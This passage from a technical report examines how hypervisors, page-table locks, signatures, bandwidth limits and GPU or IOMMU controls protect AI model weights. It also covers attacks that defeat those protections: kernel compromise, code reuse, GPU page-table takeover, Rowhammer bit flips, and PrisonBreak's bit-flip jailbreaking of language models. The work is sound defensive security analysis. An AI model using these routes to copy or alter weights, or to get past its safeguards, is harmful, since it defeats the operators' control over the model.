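HLAT suits kernel code better than weights. Kernel code normally appears at the same virtual addresses in every process, so one protected range is enough. The weights are at addresses in the inference process that other processes can use for their own data. The hypervisor would therefore have to change its tables whenever the guest switched processes, or the guest would have to keep the weights' range free in every process. The second option seems manageable on a server with a single job.

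Even an uncompromised Linux kernel sometimes moves a page to a different guest-physical address to free larger contiguous blocks of memory, then updates the process's page tables to match. The copy at the new address would not be write-protected. To prevent this, the loading program has to tell the kernel to keep the weight pages where they are, but a compromised kernel can ignore that request.

HLAT also leaves the program's pointers exposed. The inference program uses these stored addresses to find each block of weights, so an intruder who changes one can make the program read different numbers without changing any page table. The hypervisor could lock a table of pointers that stays fixed after loading. But the program copies pointers into processor registers, and the guest kernel saves and restores those registers each time it interrupts the program, so an intruder who controls the kernel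 can change the pointers then. Page permissions cannot fully prevent this while the program depends on that kernel.

The same goes for the other data that shapes an answer. The guest holds the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the settings for choosing each next word, and often the switches for safety filters. The hypervisor can lock the parts that stay constant, but not the intermediate results of each calculation, because the program has to write those for every request.

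Adapters deserve particular care. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a large model without changing the original numbers. In the common low-rank design, a layer with weight matrix *W* and input *x* computes

*Wx* + *B*(*Ax*) = (*W* + *BA*)*x*

where *A* and *B* are two narrow matrices. Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million numbers. If *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, the adapter has about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. An attacker who can write to those can shift the layer's effective weights while every page of *W* stays locked. An operator who locks the base model and leaves the adapters writable has therefore protected much less than the page count suggests. The remedy is easy, at least for an adapter that does not change during service: verify it and lock it like the rest.

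### Reusing code that is already there

Locking code pages stops an attacker from adding instructions or editing existing ones, but not from running the existing ones in a harmful order. In return-oriented programming, the attacker uses a memory flaw to overwrite the return addresses that tell a program where to continue after each function. The program then runs short fragments of its own approved code in a sequence the attacker chose. The fragments are all on executable pages, so running them causes no EPT violation.

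Salaün states that Heki does not cover attacks that reuse existing code and leaves them to the guest's control-flow integrity, a family of defences that restrict where a program may jump. The gap matters to a model owner because the inference program can already read weights and send data over a network, so an attacker who can redirect its execution may not need any new code to steal the model.

Intel processors have a hardware defence called control-flow enforcement technology (CET), which, among other things, keeps a second, protected copy of return addresses and compares the two. In principle, CET complements locked code pages well, but it has caused problems when combined with KVM's new support for mode-based execute control. In May 2026, in the discussion under Bonzini's patches, David Riley of the server-software company Proxmox reported that a Windows guest with VBS failed to boot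 when KVM offered it both features, and that the host's processors sometimes locked up. The guest started normally with CET turned off. Bonzini suspected the CET support rather than mode-based execute control.

Interpreted code is another gap, and probably a larger one for AI servers, because much inference software is written in Python. The hypervisor can lock the Python interpreter, which is machine code. But the interpreter treats the Python program as data, and that program can be in ordinary writable memory. An attacker who modifies it can change what the inference code does without creating a new executable page. An operator can narrow the gap by moving the sensitive parts into compiled code, or by locking the memory that holds the Python program where the interpreter allows it.

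### Legitimate writes

A server that loads one model and runs it until shutdown can keep its locks forever. Many servers are less tidy.

A hypervisor can't lock the weights read-only during full fine-tuning, which trains the whole model further and typically changes every weight at every step. The sensible arrangement is to fine-tune on one machine and load the finished model on another, where the weights can be locked. Training only an adapter is easier to accommodate because the base weights can stay locked while the much smaller adapter changes.

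To swap one model for another, the hypervisor must unlock the old model's pages. This is a risk if the guest kernel can request the unlocking, since an intruder could request it while the inference program is still using those pages and then alter them. If the hypervisor wiped each page before making it writable, the intruder could still interrupt the service but could not quietly edit the old model. A simpler policy is never to unlock pages, and to start a new virtual machine for each new model. That makes swaps slower but avoids the question of who may authorise them.

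Code that the server compiles at run time is harder to protect because the compiler has to write it to a page before the CPU can run it. Frameworks such as PyTorch can compile parts of a model into machine code for the server's hardware. Heki's second version handles the equivalent case in the kernel by letting the guest fill a writable page and then make it read-only and executable. Salaün admits that only the guest authenticates the result, so a compromised guest could approve its own malicious code.

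Signatures don't solve this directly, because code generated at runtime cannot have been signed in advance. An operator can compile everything before deployment and sign the output, giving up some flexibility. Otherwise, the compiler has to run where the guest kernel cannot reach it, which adds a large and complicated program to the trusted computing base. For a stable service, compiling ahead of time looks like the better choice.

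LVBS has a promising approach to planned changes in kernel code. In Vu's design, the secure kernel authenticates a patch, changes the page permissions and copies the patch into place as one indivisible operation, so the guest kernel never gains write access to the page. Vu listed most of this as future work, but the same approach would work equally well for updates to weights and adapters.

### Checking weights as they load

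Hashes and signatures can detect changes to the copy of a file in memory as well as to the file itself. A hash is a short value computed from data, and a signature on the hash shows that the model's owner approved that data. A page lock keeps the result of the check valid for as long as the model is in service, not only at the moment the check runs.

The order of the steps matters. If the server hashes the weights and then locks them, an intruder has a chance to change them in between. A safer sequence is:

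1. The loading program copies the weights into memory.
2. The hypervisor makes the pages read-only and flushes the old translations from every core.
3. A component that the guest kernel cannot alter hashes the pages and compares the results with a signed list.
4. If they match, the service starts. Otherwise the component wipes the pages.

With one 32-byte hash for each 2 MB page, the hashes for the 70 GB model take up only about 1 MB. Separate hashes also let several cores share the work and make it possible to identify which page fails the check. Assuming each core hashes 2 GB per second, checking the whole model would take 35 seconds on one core and a little over two seconds on sixteen.

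The checking component needs to run outside the guest kernel, which could otherwise report a match regardless of what the pages contained. It could run in the hypervisor, but Salaün argues against adding authentication code there because a flaw in the hypervisor endangers every virtual machine on the server. The proposed alternatives are the host program that manages the virtual machine and a small, dedicated virtual machine like the one in VBS.

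LVBS does its equivalent check at level 1 when the guest loads a kernel module. The loaded module differs from its file because loading fills in addresses that depend on where the module is placed in memory. According to Vu, the secure kernel verifies the signature, rebuilds the module independently and compares the result with the guest kernel's version. It asks the hypervisor to set the module's final permissions only after these steps.

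When loading a model, a server may convert the weights to a smaller number format or rearrange them for faster access, and then the hashes of the original file no longer match the weights in memory. If the conversion always gives the same result, the owner can sign hashes of the converted weights in advance. If it doesn't, the component that checks the hashes has to do the conversion itself.

A valid signature shows that the owner once approved a set of weights, so an intruder could load an old version with weaker safeguards and it would pass the signature check. LVBS deals with the same problem in kernel modules by copying lists of revoked keys and hashes into level 1 before the first user process starts. A model owner would need a similar list of withdrawn versions, or a rule that limits a server to one specified version.

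## Why read traps do little against copying

A hypervisor can make the weights' pages read-only because inference never writes to them, but it has to allow reads for inference to work. The read bit in an EPT entry allows or forbids a read regardless of what the program does with the value afterwards, so whoever controls the inference code can also read the weights and copy them.

With a single set of EPT tables, the permissions apply to the whole guest. The guest kernel can therefore also read the page, as can any program for which the kernel maps it.

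The hypervisor could instead deny every read and examine each one as it traps. That would make inference on the CPU extremely slow, and the traps would still provide too little information to distinguish theft from normal use.

### One page and three readers

Suppose a small model runs on the CPU, and three readers access the same page of weights. The inference process reads it for a multiplication, an administrator inspects it through a debugger attached to that process, and an intruder who controls the guest kernel reads it to copy the model.

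If the page is readable, all three succeed without a trap, and the hypervisor sees nothing. If the hypervisor has removed read permission, each attempt traps. The trap record and the guest's saved registers then show the following:

| Reader | What the hypervisor sees | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Inference process | A read by user code, at the process's own virtual address, with its page tables in use | Whether the value is going into a multiplication or into a file for a thief |
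| Debugger | Usually a read by kernel code, at a kernel address, with the debugger's page tables in use | Whether the administrator is fixing a fault or copying the model |
| Compromised kernel | A read by kernel code, at a kernel address, with any process's page tables in use | Whether the kernel is moving the page, serving a debugger or stealing the weights |

The debugger's read comes from the kernel because a Linux debugger normally asks the kernel to fetch another process's memory.

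A hypervisor could allow only the inference process's own code to read the page during service. This would block the debugger and the simplest kind of theft by the kernel. But an intruder in the kernel can tamper with the inference process's saved registers to make that process read the page for them. An attacker who broke in through the inference process can already read the page under this rule.

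The pattern of reads doesn't help much in detecting copying. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so it reads every weight each time it computes a token. A thief has to read each weight only once to copy the whole model, so those reads can look like the computation of one more token.

Read traps make more sense for any copy of the weights left in main memory after they are loaded onto the GPU. The CPU no longer needs that copy, so any read of it is suspicious, and the hypervisor can block every read without slowing inference. However, wiping the copy is simpler and safer.

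### Keys can hide in code, but weights can't

Execute-only pages seem to offer a way to use a secret without making it readable. Hornetz (2024) got this to work for encryption keys in the master's thesis *Execute-Only Memory as a Security Hardening Feature on x86-64*. A guest program writes a key into its own instructions as constants, and a modified Xen hypervisor then makes the page containing them execute-only. The program can encrypt data by running the code, but even the guest kernel can't read the key. The hypervisor overwrites the page before making it readable again.

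The key still passes through the processor's registers, where a compromised kernel could find it by interrupting the program. Hornetz's hypervisor therefore clears those registers at every interrupt, and the program has to recover and continue. The AES cipher ran only 0.33% slower than a well-optimised ordinary version, even with other programs competing for the CPU. HMAC-SHA256, a method of authenticating messages, ran at less than a tenth of its usual speed, mainly because Hornetz had to rewrite much of it so that a compromised kernel could not redirect its execution.

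This method suits weights much less well than keys. A single 4 KB page held up to 93 AES keys, and few programs need that many. The x86 instruction that loads an eight-byte constant is ten bytes long, so the 70 GB model would become at least 87.5 GB of code, which a GPU could not use. Hornetz considers extending the method from individual values to whole regions of memory impractical and perhaps impossible.

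A neural network layer can also reveal its weights through use, whereas a good cipher reveals nothing useful about its key, however often an attacker uses it. The layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, so an attacker who can choose enough inputs and see the exact results can solve for *W*. Hiding the matrix would achieve little if the attacker could still call the layer freely.

A better use of execute-only memory is to hide the key that decrypts the weight file. The hypervisor can withdraw the key's page once the model has loaded, so an intruder who arrives later can't use the key to decrypt the file on disk. This does not protect the plaintext weights already in memory. Hornetz has the same problem with copy-protected media, where the key can stay hidden but the decrypted film ends up in readable memory.

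Execute-only memory doesn't reliably hide the inference code either. Hornetz reports that an attacker with kernel privileges could reconstruct protected code with high accuracy by repeatedly interrupting it.

### Giving chosen code its own view

A hypervisor can keep several EPTs for one guest, each giving a different view of memory, and map the weights in only one of them. The inference code would run in that view, while the guest kernel and everything else would run in a view without those pages.

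Guest software can switch views without a trap by using Intel's VMFUNC instruction, which works at any privilege level. According to *VMX Non-Root Operation*, a chapter of Intel's manual, the guest can choose only from a list of up to 512 views that the hypervisor set up in advance.

Narayanan and Burtsev (2023), in *The Opportunities and Limitations of Extended Page Table Switching for Fine-Grained Isolation*, describe a typical switch:

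1. The calling program jumps to a small piece of entry code at an address that both views contain.
2. The entry code saves the caller's registers and clears any that the other side does not need.
3. It runs VMFUNC. The registers keep their values, but from the next instruction onward the processor uses the new view.
4. Code in the new view sets up its own stack and calls the requested function. The return trip works the same way.

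The instruction itself takes 109 to 147 processor cycles, or at most about 49 nanoseconds at 3 GHz. If a model with 80 layers entered and left the protected view once per layer, the switches would add about 8 microseconds per token, plus the time to save and restore registers. That is very little for a model running on a CPU.

The switch is hard to make safe because any code in the guest can run VMFUNC, and the instruction has no fixed entry point. The processor continues at the next address, now with access to whatever the new view contains. One remedy is to have the two sides share no virtual addresses except those of the entry code, so that a switch from anywhere else lands on an unmapped address and fails. Another is to search all executable code for byte sequences that form the instruction and rewrite them.

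Kernel code is harder to confine because it can normally edit page tables and control registers. Narayanan and Burtsev give the confined code read-only access to its page tables and have the hypervisor check any change to sensitive registers. They also route interrupts through protected entry code, because an interrupt could otherwise let the confined code corrupt the main kernel's memory.

Researchers have built several working systems this way. Narayanan and Burtsev credit SeCage (2015) as the first to use view switching for isolation. SkyBridge used it for fast calls between processes, and EPTI used it to separate kernel memory from user programs as a defence against the Meltdown processor flaw. Narayanan and Burtsev's own system confines parts of the Linux kernel, such as drivers. *Undertow* removes critical data from the views in which untrusted kernel code runs. Xen, a widely used hypervisor,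 has allowed up to 10 views per guest since version 4.6, according to the Xen Project's *Stealthy monitoring with Xen altp2m*.

Narayanan and Burtsev doubt that the many rules about memory layout are practical for production systems. They also note that cloud customers, whose machines already run under a provider's hypervisor, would need an efficient way to run one hypervisor inside another.

A separate view would stop the debugger and the compromised kernel from reading the weights directly, but code running inside the view could still read them, so the operator has to decide how much code to put there. If the view contains only the multiplication routines, the code is small enough to check carefully, but the kernel can call those routines and work out the weights from the results. If the view contains the whole computation from prompt to next token, each call leaks much less information,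 but the operator has to trust far more code.

### Showing the kernel only encrypted pages

A kernel that can't access a program's pages can't do its normal work on them, such as moving them to disk when memory runs short. *Overshadow* (Chen, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2008) describes a modified VMware hypervisor that avoids this problem by letting the kernel handle a protected program's pages, but only in encrypted form.

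The program sees plaintext when it uses one of its pages. If the kernel then accesses the page, the hypervisor removes it from the program's view, encrypts it, records a hash of the result and lets the kernel proceed. When the program needs the page again, the hypervisor checks the hash and decrypts the page. If the hash doesn't match, something has altered the page, and the hypervisor ends the program.

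The hypervisor also hides the program's registers whenever the kernel takes over. A small layer of extra code inside the program handles its requests to the kernel, so neither the program nor the kernel needs changes.

Overshadow kept its different views in page tables that the hypervisor maintained in software. *InkTag* (Hofmann, Kim and colleagues, 2013) is a similar system built on KVM, with two sets of EPT tables. One set maps the plaintext pages of protected programs, and the other maps everything else. If the kernel tries to access a plaintext page, it causes an EPT violation, and the hypervisor encrypts the page before the kernel can read it.

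InkTag also closes the remapping gap left by page locks. The kernel has to report each change to a protected program's page tables, along with a token from the program that identifies the memory it requested. The hypervisor installs the mapping only if the page's address and contents match. Hofmann and colleagues call this "paraverification", because the untrusted kernel has to help the hypervisor verify the kernel's changes.

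Both systems slowed down programs that often call on the kernel. System calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, took three to five times as long under Overshadow, and InkTag made the simplest one about 56 times slower. Programs that mostly calculate fared much better:

| Test | Overshadow | InkTag |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CPU benchmarks | Very little overhead overall | Nine of twelve within 3%; the worst 14% slower |
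| Apache web server | Within 1% of normal throughput on a 100-megabit network | 2% lower throughput, 13% higher latency |
| Heavier application | Database kept more than 70% of normal performance | Wiki slowed by a factor of 1.54 |

Inference on a CPU is mostly calculation on pages that stay in place, so it would probably perform more like the CPU benchmarks than the wiki. Overshadow's design is a problem on a GPU server because it gives virtual devices only the encrypted form of a protected page, and a GPU could not compute with encrypted weights unless it also had the key.

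Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the protected program limits the system's security. If the program has an exploitable bug or a command that dumps its memory, a hostile kernel may be able to get the data out. InkTag likewise does not stop a program from leaking its own secret data.

The program also has to rely on the results a hostile kernel returns from system calls, a problem Ports and Garfinkel explored soon after Overshadow appeared. In *Iago Attacks* (2013), Checkoway and Shacham showed that a malicious kernel could take control of even a four-line Linux program just by choosing those results. They tested ordinary Linux programs under an abstract version of this kind of protection and did not claim to have broken Overshadow itself. InkTag defends against the best-known form of the attack by checking that newly allocated memory doesn't overlap memory already in use. Checkoway and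 Shacham concluded that such protection suits specialised programs with a small, carefully designed interface to the kernel better than unmodified general-purpose ones. An inference program written for the purpose could have such an interface, but a typical Python-based one would not.

A kernel that can't read a program's pages can also learn about its data by tracking which pages the program uses. In *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, Xu, Cui and Peinado recovered complete text documents and the outlines of JPEG images from programs protected by InkTag and by Haven, which relies on trusted hardware. They questioned whether Overshadow's aim of protecting unmodified programs was still tenable.

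This leak is probably less serious for weights than for documents. A dense model uses its weight pages in the same order regardless of the weights' values, so the order reveals the model's structure but little about those values. User prompts may be more exposed, particularly in models that use different groups of weights for different inputs.

### Moving the model out of the guest

An operator can move a program to a separate partition that the main guest cannot access, instead of protecting it inside an untrusted operating system. Chen and colleagues describe three earlier designs of this kind. NGSCB, a Microsoft proposal, put the sensitive part of each application under a small trusted operating system that ran next to Windows. Proxos ran sensitive applications in their own virtual machine and forwarded some of their system calls to an ordinary virtual machine. Terra gave each application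 a whole virtual machine with software chosen to suit its security needs.

A partition works well for a secret that only a little code needs to use. For example, it can hold a signing key and return signatures without releasing the key. But if a partition stored model weights and the main guest did the calculations, the partition would have to release the weights to the guest. The inference software therefore has to run in the partition too.

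That software then becomes part of the trusted computing base. It processes text from untrusted users, and a flaw in it could expose the weights however well the partition is isolated. Moving the model still stops the web server, the administrators' tools and the main guest kernel from reading the weights. The security gain depends on what else the inference software needs. If it needs a full Linux kernel, a GPU driver and thousands of Python packages, the partition may not be much safer than the guest it replaced.

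### Inspecting the guest from outside

Virtual machine introspection means examining a guest's memory and registers from outside the guest. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2003 proposal by Garfinkel and Rosenblum. An intruder who controls the guest kernel can disable security software inside the guest but can't reach a monitor in the hypervisor.

The monitor reads raw bytes, but it needs information about processes, files and users. This mismatch is called the semantic gap. Eight bytes in memory might be several weights, a pointer or part of a password. To identify the running process, the monitor needs the location of the kernel's process list and the layout of each entry, both of which depend on the kernel version.

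Tools such as the open-source library LibVMI use information about the particular kernel to do this translation. Other researchers have tried to generate the translation automatically. Hofmann and colleagues call these methods fragile and say they generally assume a weak attacker. An attacker who controls the kernel can move its records from where the monitor expects them, or falsify them.

Introspection can still catch intruders who might go on to steal a model. Qu and colleagues give the example of a rootkit, malicious software hidden in the kernel, that copies out weights and conceals its activity. On a simulated Arm processor, their monitor, RealmEye, detected a real rootkit, Diamorphine, when it hid a process and when it altered the kernel's table of system calls. RealmEye is for confidential virtual machines, whose memory an ordinary hypervisor can't read. A monitor on an AI server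 could also search the guest's page tables to check whether any process besides the inference process maps the weight pages.

Even if the monitor could use raw memory to identify the reading process perfectly, it would not be able to determine why the process is reading. If an attacker takes over the inference process by reusing its existing code, the expected process is still running approved code and reading the right pages. The theft is easier to distinguish from normal inference when the process tries to send tens of gigabytes elsewhere.

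### Limiting what leaves

Outbound controls don't need to work out why a program read the weights. They restrict where data can go and how fast.

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a research environment that allows outgoing traffic only to approved internet addresses. This stops a thief from uploading the model directly to their own server, but not from misusing an approved destination.

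In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, the limits make them slow to copy out, and security systems can block a transfer if they detect unusual traffic. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would have great difficulty getting a model out before being detected.

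The limit has to apply to the combined traffic leaving the whole area that holds the weights. If a hundred servers hold copies of the 70 GB model and each may send one megabit per second, a thief who controls them all can send a different part from each and finish in about an hour and a half instead of six and a half days. The thief can also halve the transfer time by first rounding each one-byte weight to four bits, though the model usually loses some quality.

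The limit on outgoing data can't be lower than what the service needs to send legitimate answers. A service that produces 10,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends out roughly 3.5 GB of text a day. An attacker who could replace all of that text with weights would need 20 days to send the full model. Customers would notice immediately, so a careful thief would hide a little data in each answer and take much longer. The 2025 work on verifying inference addresses this case by checking whether the model would plausibly have produced the answers that the server sent.

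A hypervisor can enforce a bandwidth limit if all the guest's traffic passes through a virtual network card that the hypervisor controls. An intruder in the guest kernel can't raise that limit without also compromising the hypervisor. A limit in separate network hardware, as the draft SL5 standard requires, would still hold if the hypervisor were compromised.

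## GPU memory, device transfers and bit flips

EPT controls only the memory accesses that guest software makes on the CPU. On most AI servers, the GPU does nearly all the reading of weights, from its own memory and through its own page tables, so EPT does little to protect the copy of the weights in GPU memory. The GPU also accesses main memory by DMA, which is controlled by a third set of tables in the IOMMU. A device can therefore still have access to a page that EPT protects from the CPU.

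### The GPU's page tables

Each process that runs code on an NVIDIA GPU has its own virtual address space on the GPU. As Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach*, a study of attacks on GPU memory, the GPU translates virtual addresses with a tree of page tables much like a CPU's, using pages of 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB. The entry for a page gives its physical address, marks whether it is read-only, and records whether it is in GPU memory or main memory. The tables are stored in GPU memory.

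The GPU driver creates and fills in these tables, and it runs in the kernel of whichever operating system controls the GPU. Under passthrough, where the hypervisor assigns a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine, the driver runs in the guest kernel. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes passthrough as typical for confidential virtual machines and notes that the virtual machine then has every privilege it needs to configure the GPU.

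The guest kernel can edit the GPU's page tables but not EPT, so the GPU's tables lack EPT's main advantage. The driver could in principle mark the weights read-only for the GPU, which would stop a stray write by a faulty GPU program, but an intruder who controls the guest kernel could make them writable again.

The driver may also move weights automatically. With unified virtual memory, an optional NVIDIA feature, CPU and GPU programs share one range of addresses, and the driver moves pages between main memory and GPU memory as programs use them. When GPU memory runs short, the driver moves the least recently used pages back to main memory. Weights loaded this way could reappear there in plaintext long after startup, on pages that the hypervisor never locked. An operator can avoid this by loading the weights into ordinary GPU allocations, which stay in GPU memory.

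### The CPU's window into GPU memory

The CPU can read and write GPU memory through a range of physical addresses that the GPU provides over PCIe. To let a guest use this range, the hypervisor maps it into guest-physical memory with EPT entries. The hypervisor can use those entries to make the range read-only, remove it or trap every access to it.

On many desktop computers, the CPU can directly access only 256 MB of GPU memory at a time. Data-centre GPUs usually expose all of their memory, so without restrictions an intruder in the guest kernel could read the whole 70 GB model with ordinary CPU instructions.

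Using EPT to restrict only part of the window protects the weights poorly, because NVIDIA GPUs translate addresses in the window through their own page tables before accessing GPU memory. EPT permissions apply to positions in the window, so anyone who controls the GPU's page tables can make the same weights appear at an unrestricted position. The hypervisor has to restrict the whole window to protect the weights reliably.

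Even that closes only the most direct path. The driver needs a separate range of control registers to send commands to the GPU, and an intruder who controls the driver can use them to make the GPU copy its own memory into main memory. The hypervisor could trap and inspect each command, but it would have to interpret a complicated, partly undocumented interface that changes between GPU generations. A check inside the GPU is more practical, and NVIDIA's confidential mode includes a firewall of this kind.

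### DMA into main memory

The IOMMU translates the addresses that devices use and checks its own read and write permissions. Lin, Yan and colleagues explain that a GPU can reach all of main memory if the IOMMU is off. If it is on, the GPU can reach only the memory mapped for it in the IOMMU's tables.

With passthrough, that memory is usually everything the guest has. The hypervisor can't tell in advance which pages the guest's driver will choose for transfers, so it normally maps them all. A page of weights that is read-only in EPT is then still writable by the GPU, and an intruder who can't change it with a CPU instruction may be able to have a device do it. For any page in main memory, the two write permissions combine like this:

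| Write allowed in EPT | Write allowed in the IOMMU | What can change the page |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Guest software and the device |
| No | Yes | The device |
| Yes | No | Guest software |
| No | No | Neither |

The hypervisor controls both the EPT and the IOMMU tables, so it can make their permissions agree. While the model loads, the GPU only needs to read the weights from main memory, so read permission is enough. Once the GPU has its copy, the hypervisor can remove the IOMMU entries for those pages. Devices never need access to the pages that hold the CPU's inference code.

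As with EPT, the hardware caches translations, so the hypervisor has to flush them before a stricter permission takes full effect. The guest kernel also has to avoid using pages for transfers that the hypervisor has withdrawn from the device, because those transfers will fail. An operator can prevent these failures by reserving one region of memory for transfers and mapping only that region for the GPU.

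On suitable Intel hardware, Xen can use one set of page tables for both EPT and the IOMMU. This keeps CPU and device permissions in sync automatically, but the hypervisor then can't give the CPU and a device different rights to the same page.

### GPU code acting on GPU memory

During normal service, a GPU program reads the weights from GPU memory, multiplies them and writes the results back. EPT and the IOMMU don't check these accesses, so a GPU program that overwrote the weights would not cause a trap.

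The GPU's page tables keep different processes apart, but all the GPU code that one process launches shares one address space. A flaw in one library can therefore expose everything the inference process keeps on the GPU. Lin, Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used memory errors in GPU code to take over its execution and tamper with models. They also cite work in which a model's output was recovered from GPU memory that a previous program had not cleared.

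The inference code that runs on the GPU is in the same memory as the weights. A hash taken as the server loads that code can show what was loaded, but EPT cannot prevent later changes to it.

A hypervisor could protect GPU memory much as it protects main memory if it filled in the GPU's page tables itself and let the guest kernel only request changes. That would move a good part of the driver into the trusted computing base. Lin, Yan and colleagues had to modify NVIDIA's driver just to learn where the driver puts the GPU's page tables, which suggests that anyone outside NVIDIA would face a lot of work.

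### When the CPU and accelerator share memory

In phones, cars and small embedded computers, the CPU and the AI accelerator often share DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, so the weights never move to a separate GPU memory.

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) measured how exposed model weights are on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines. Naskar loaded two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and a small language model, DistilBERT-Tiny. A process with administrator privileges recovered every byte of all three models' weights from the shared memory without exploiting any software flaw.

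A hypervisor could do more to protect the weights on such a machine than on a GPU server. Once the weights are loaded, the CPU doesn't need to read them, so the hypervisor could block all CPU access to those pages and let only the accelerator read them. On the Jetson, which has an Arm processor, it would use Arm's counterparts to EPT and the IOMMU. Blocking CPU access should stop the direct read that Naskar demonstrated, though an intruder who controlled the accelerator's driver might still be able to make the accelerator copy the weights elsewhere.

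Naskar makes the same point about agreement between tables, noting that restrictions on the CPU do not stop a DMA engine from reading the same pages. The IOMMU's configuration and the firmware that sets it are therefore part of the trusted computing base.

Naskar's own proposal, Tessera, keeps only encrypted weights in shared memory. A hardware unit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts each 64-byte piece as the accelerator fetches it, and the plaintext exists only briefly in the accelerator's small internal memory. This would also prevent an attacker from reading the weights by attaching a probe to the memory chips, which page permissions cannot do.

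The unit prepares its decryption data while it waits for memory to respond. On three test systems, software took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds to generate that data for 64 bytes, while a memory access took 38.7 to 71.6 nanoseconds. Naskar projects that Tessera would reach 98.4% of the maximum memory bandwidth. But no Tessera chip has been built, and the projection comes from a model that omits some of the delays in real memory systems.

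Encryption of the kind Tessera uses hides the weights but does not by itself reveal changes to them. The unit recovers the plaintext *M* from the ciphertext *C* by combining it bit by bit with a secret sequence *K*:

*M* = *C* ⊕ *K*

If one bit of *C* changes in memory, the same bit of *M* changes, and the accelerator computes with a different weight.

### How Rowhammer changes memory without writing to it

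DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are in closely packed rows. Each time the chip opens a row to read it, cells in neighbouring rows can lose a little charge. The chip refreshes the charge in all cells periodically, every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory that many GPUs use. If a program makes the chip open the same rows often enough between refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that its bit changes. Researchers first publicly reported this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014.

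Permission checks cannot block the bit flip, and the hypervisor gets no trap, because no forbidden access takes place. The attacker only has to use memory that the tables allow, and the page that changes may be read-only in EPT, the IOMMU and the GPU's tables.

Denser memory chips are easier to disturb. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites about 139,000 row openings to flip a bit in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and as few as 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Manufacturers responded by adding an on-chip defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Researchers have repeatedly bypassed it, most recently on DDR5.

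Main memory, including the EPT tables, is therefore also at risk. A flip in those tables could in principle change a write bit from 0 to 1 or point an entry to another page. On CPUs, attackers have used flips in ordinary page tables to gain kernel privileges. A hypervisor can reduce the risk by choosing where to place data in physical memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues list several research systems that keep different security domains' memory physically apart, so that one domain's accesses do not disturb another's rows.

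Where the CPU and GPU share memory, a GPU program can also disturb memory that the CPU uses. *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* (2025) reports this on a Raspberry Pi 4, a low-cost computer with an integrated GPU.

### Damage to weights and GPU code

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that Rowhammer also works on the separate memory of an NVIDIA GPU. The researchers tested an RTX A6000 workstation card, an A100 data-centre GPU and a laptop's RTX 3080. Only the A6000 showed bit flips, eight in total across the four sections of memory they tested. These flips were enough to reduce the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 80%.

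So few flips can do so much because of how computers store numbers. A common two-byte format has a sign bit, a five-bit exponent *e* and a ten-bit fraction *f*, and a typical positive weight is

2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

For a weight of 0.125, *e* is 12, or 01100 in binary. If the first of those bits flips, *e* becomes 28 and the weight becomes 8,192, which is 65,536 times as large. That value can outweigh the others in its layer. In a one-byte format with a four-bit exponent, flipping the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 256.

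An operator would soon notice if a model stopped working, but a targeted change could be harder to detect and more dangerous, because a language model's safeguards are partly in its weights. Lin, Yan and colleagues cite PrisonBreak, an attack that used bit flips to jailbreak language models. According to the title of the PrisonBreak paper, the attack needs at most 25 flips.

*GPUBreach* also shows that an attacker can ruin a model's accuracy without changing its weights. On an RTX A6000, Lin, Yan and colleagues altered a single branch instruction in the GPU code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running times changed by less than 7%. Hashing the weights again would not have detected the attack, because they stayed the same.

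### Taking over the GPU's page tables

Lin, Yan and colleagues first used Rowhammer against the GPU's page tables so that they could alter the library code. Flipping a bit in the address part of a page table entry can give a program access to memory that isn't its own. The attack let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other processes' data. They used this access to copy a language model's weights and extract secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library.

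This is the most serious of these results for exfiltration, because a process that shares a GPU with the inference process could copy the model without breaking into the guest kernel or causing an EPT violation.

Two other groups gained similar control over GPU memory in work published around the same time. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations and found flips on nearly all the RTX A6000s, so the first vulnerable card was not an isolated case. Wan's *GeForge* also attacked a consumer card, the RTX 3060, and needed just one flip to gain control of GPU memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge produced 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on the RTX A6000.

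### From the GPU to main memory

A GPU page-table entry can point to main memory, so someone who controls the GPU's page tables can also use the GPU to reach main memory by DMA. How much of main memory they can reach depends on the IOMMU.

Hu and colleagues gained read and write access to all of main memory on a workstation with a 64-core AMD processor, starting from a program with no special privileges. The attack took 63.2 seconds on average over 100 trials. GeForge led to a root shell, which gives full administrator control of the operating system. Both attacks could reach main memory only with the IOMMU off, a common default on Ubuntu Linux.

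GPUBreach obtained a root shell with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU confined the GPU to the buffers it shares with its driver, but Lin, Yan and colleagues identified dozens of places where the driver used values from those buffers without checking them. By corrupting such values, they made the driver damage the kernel's own memory. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, attributed this last step to memory-safety bugs in the driver (The Hacker News, 2026).

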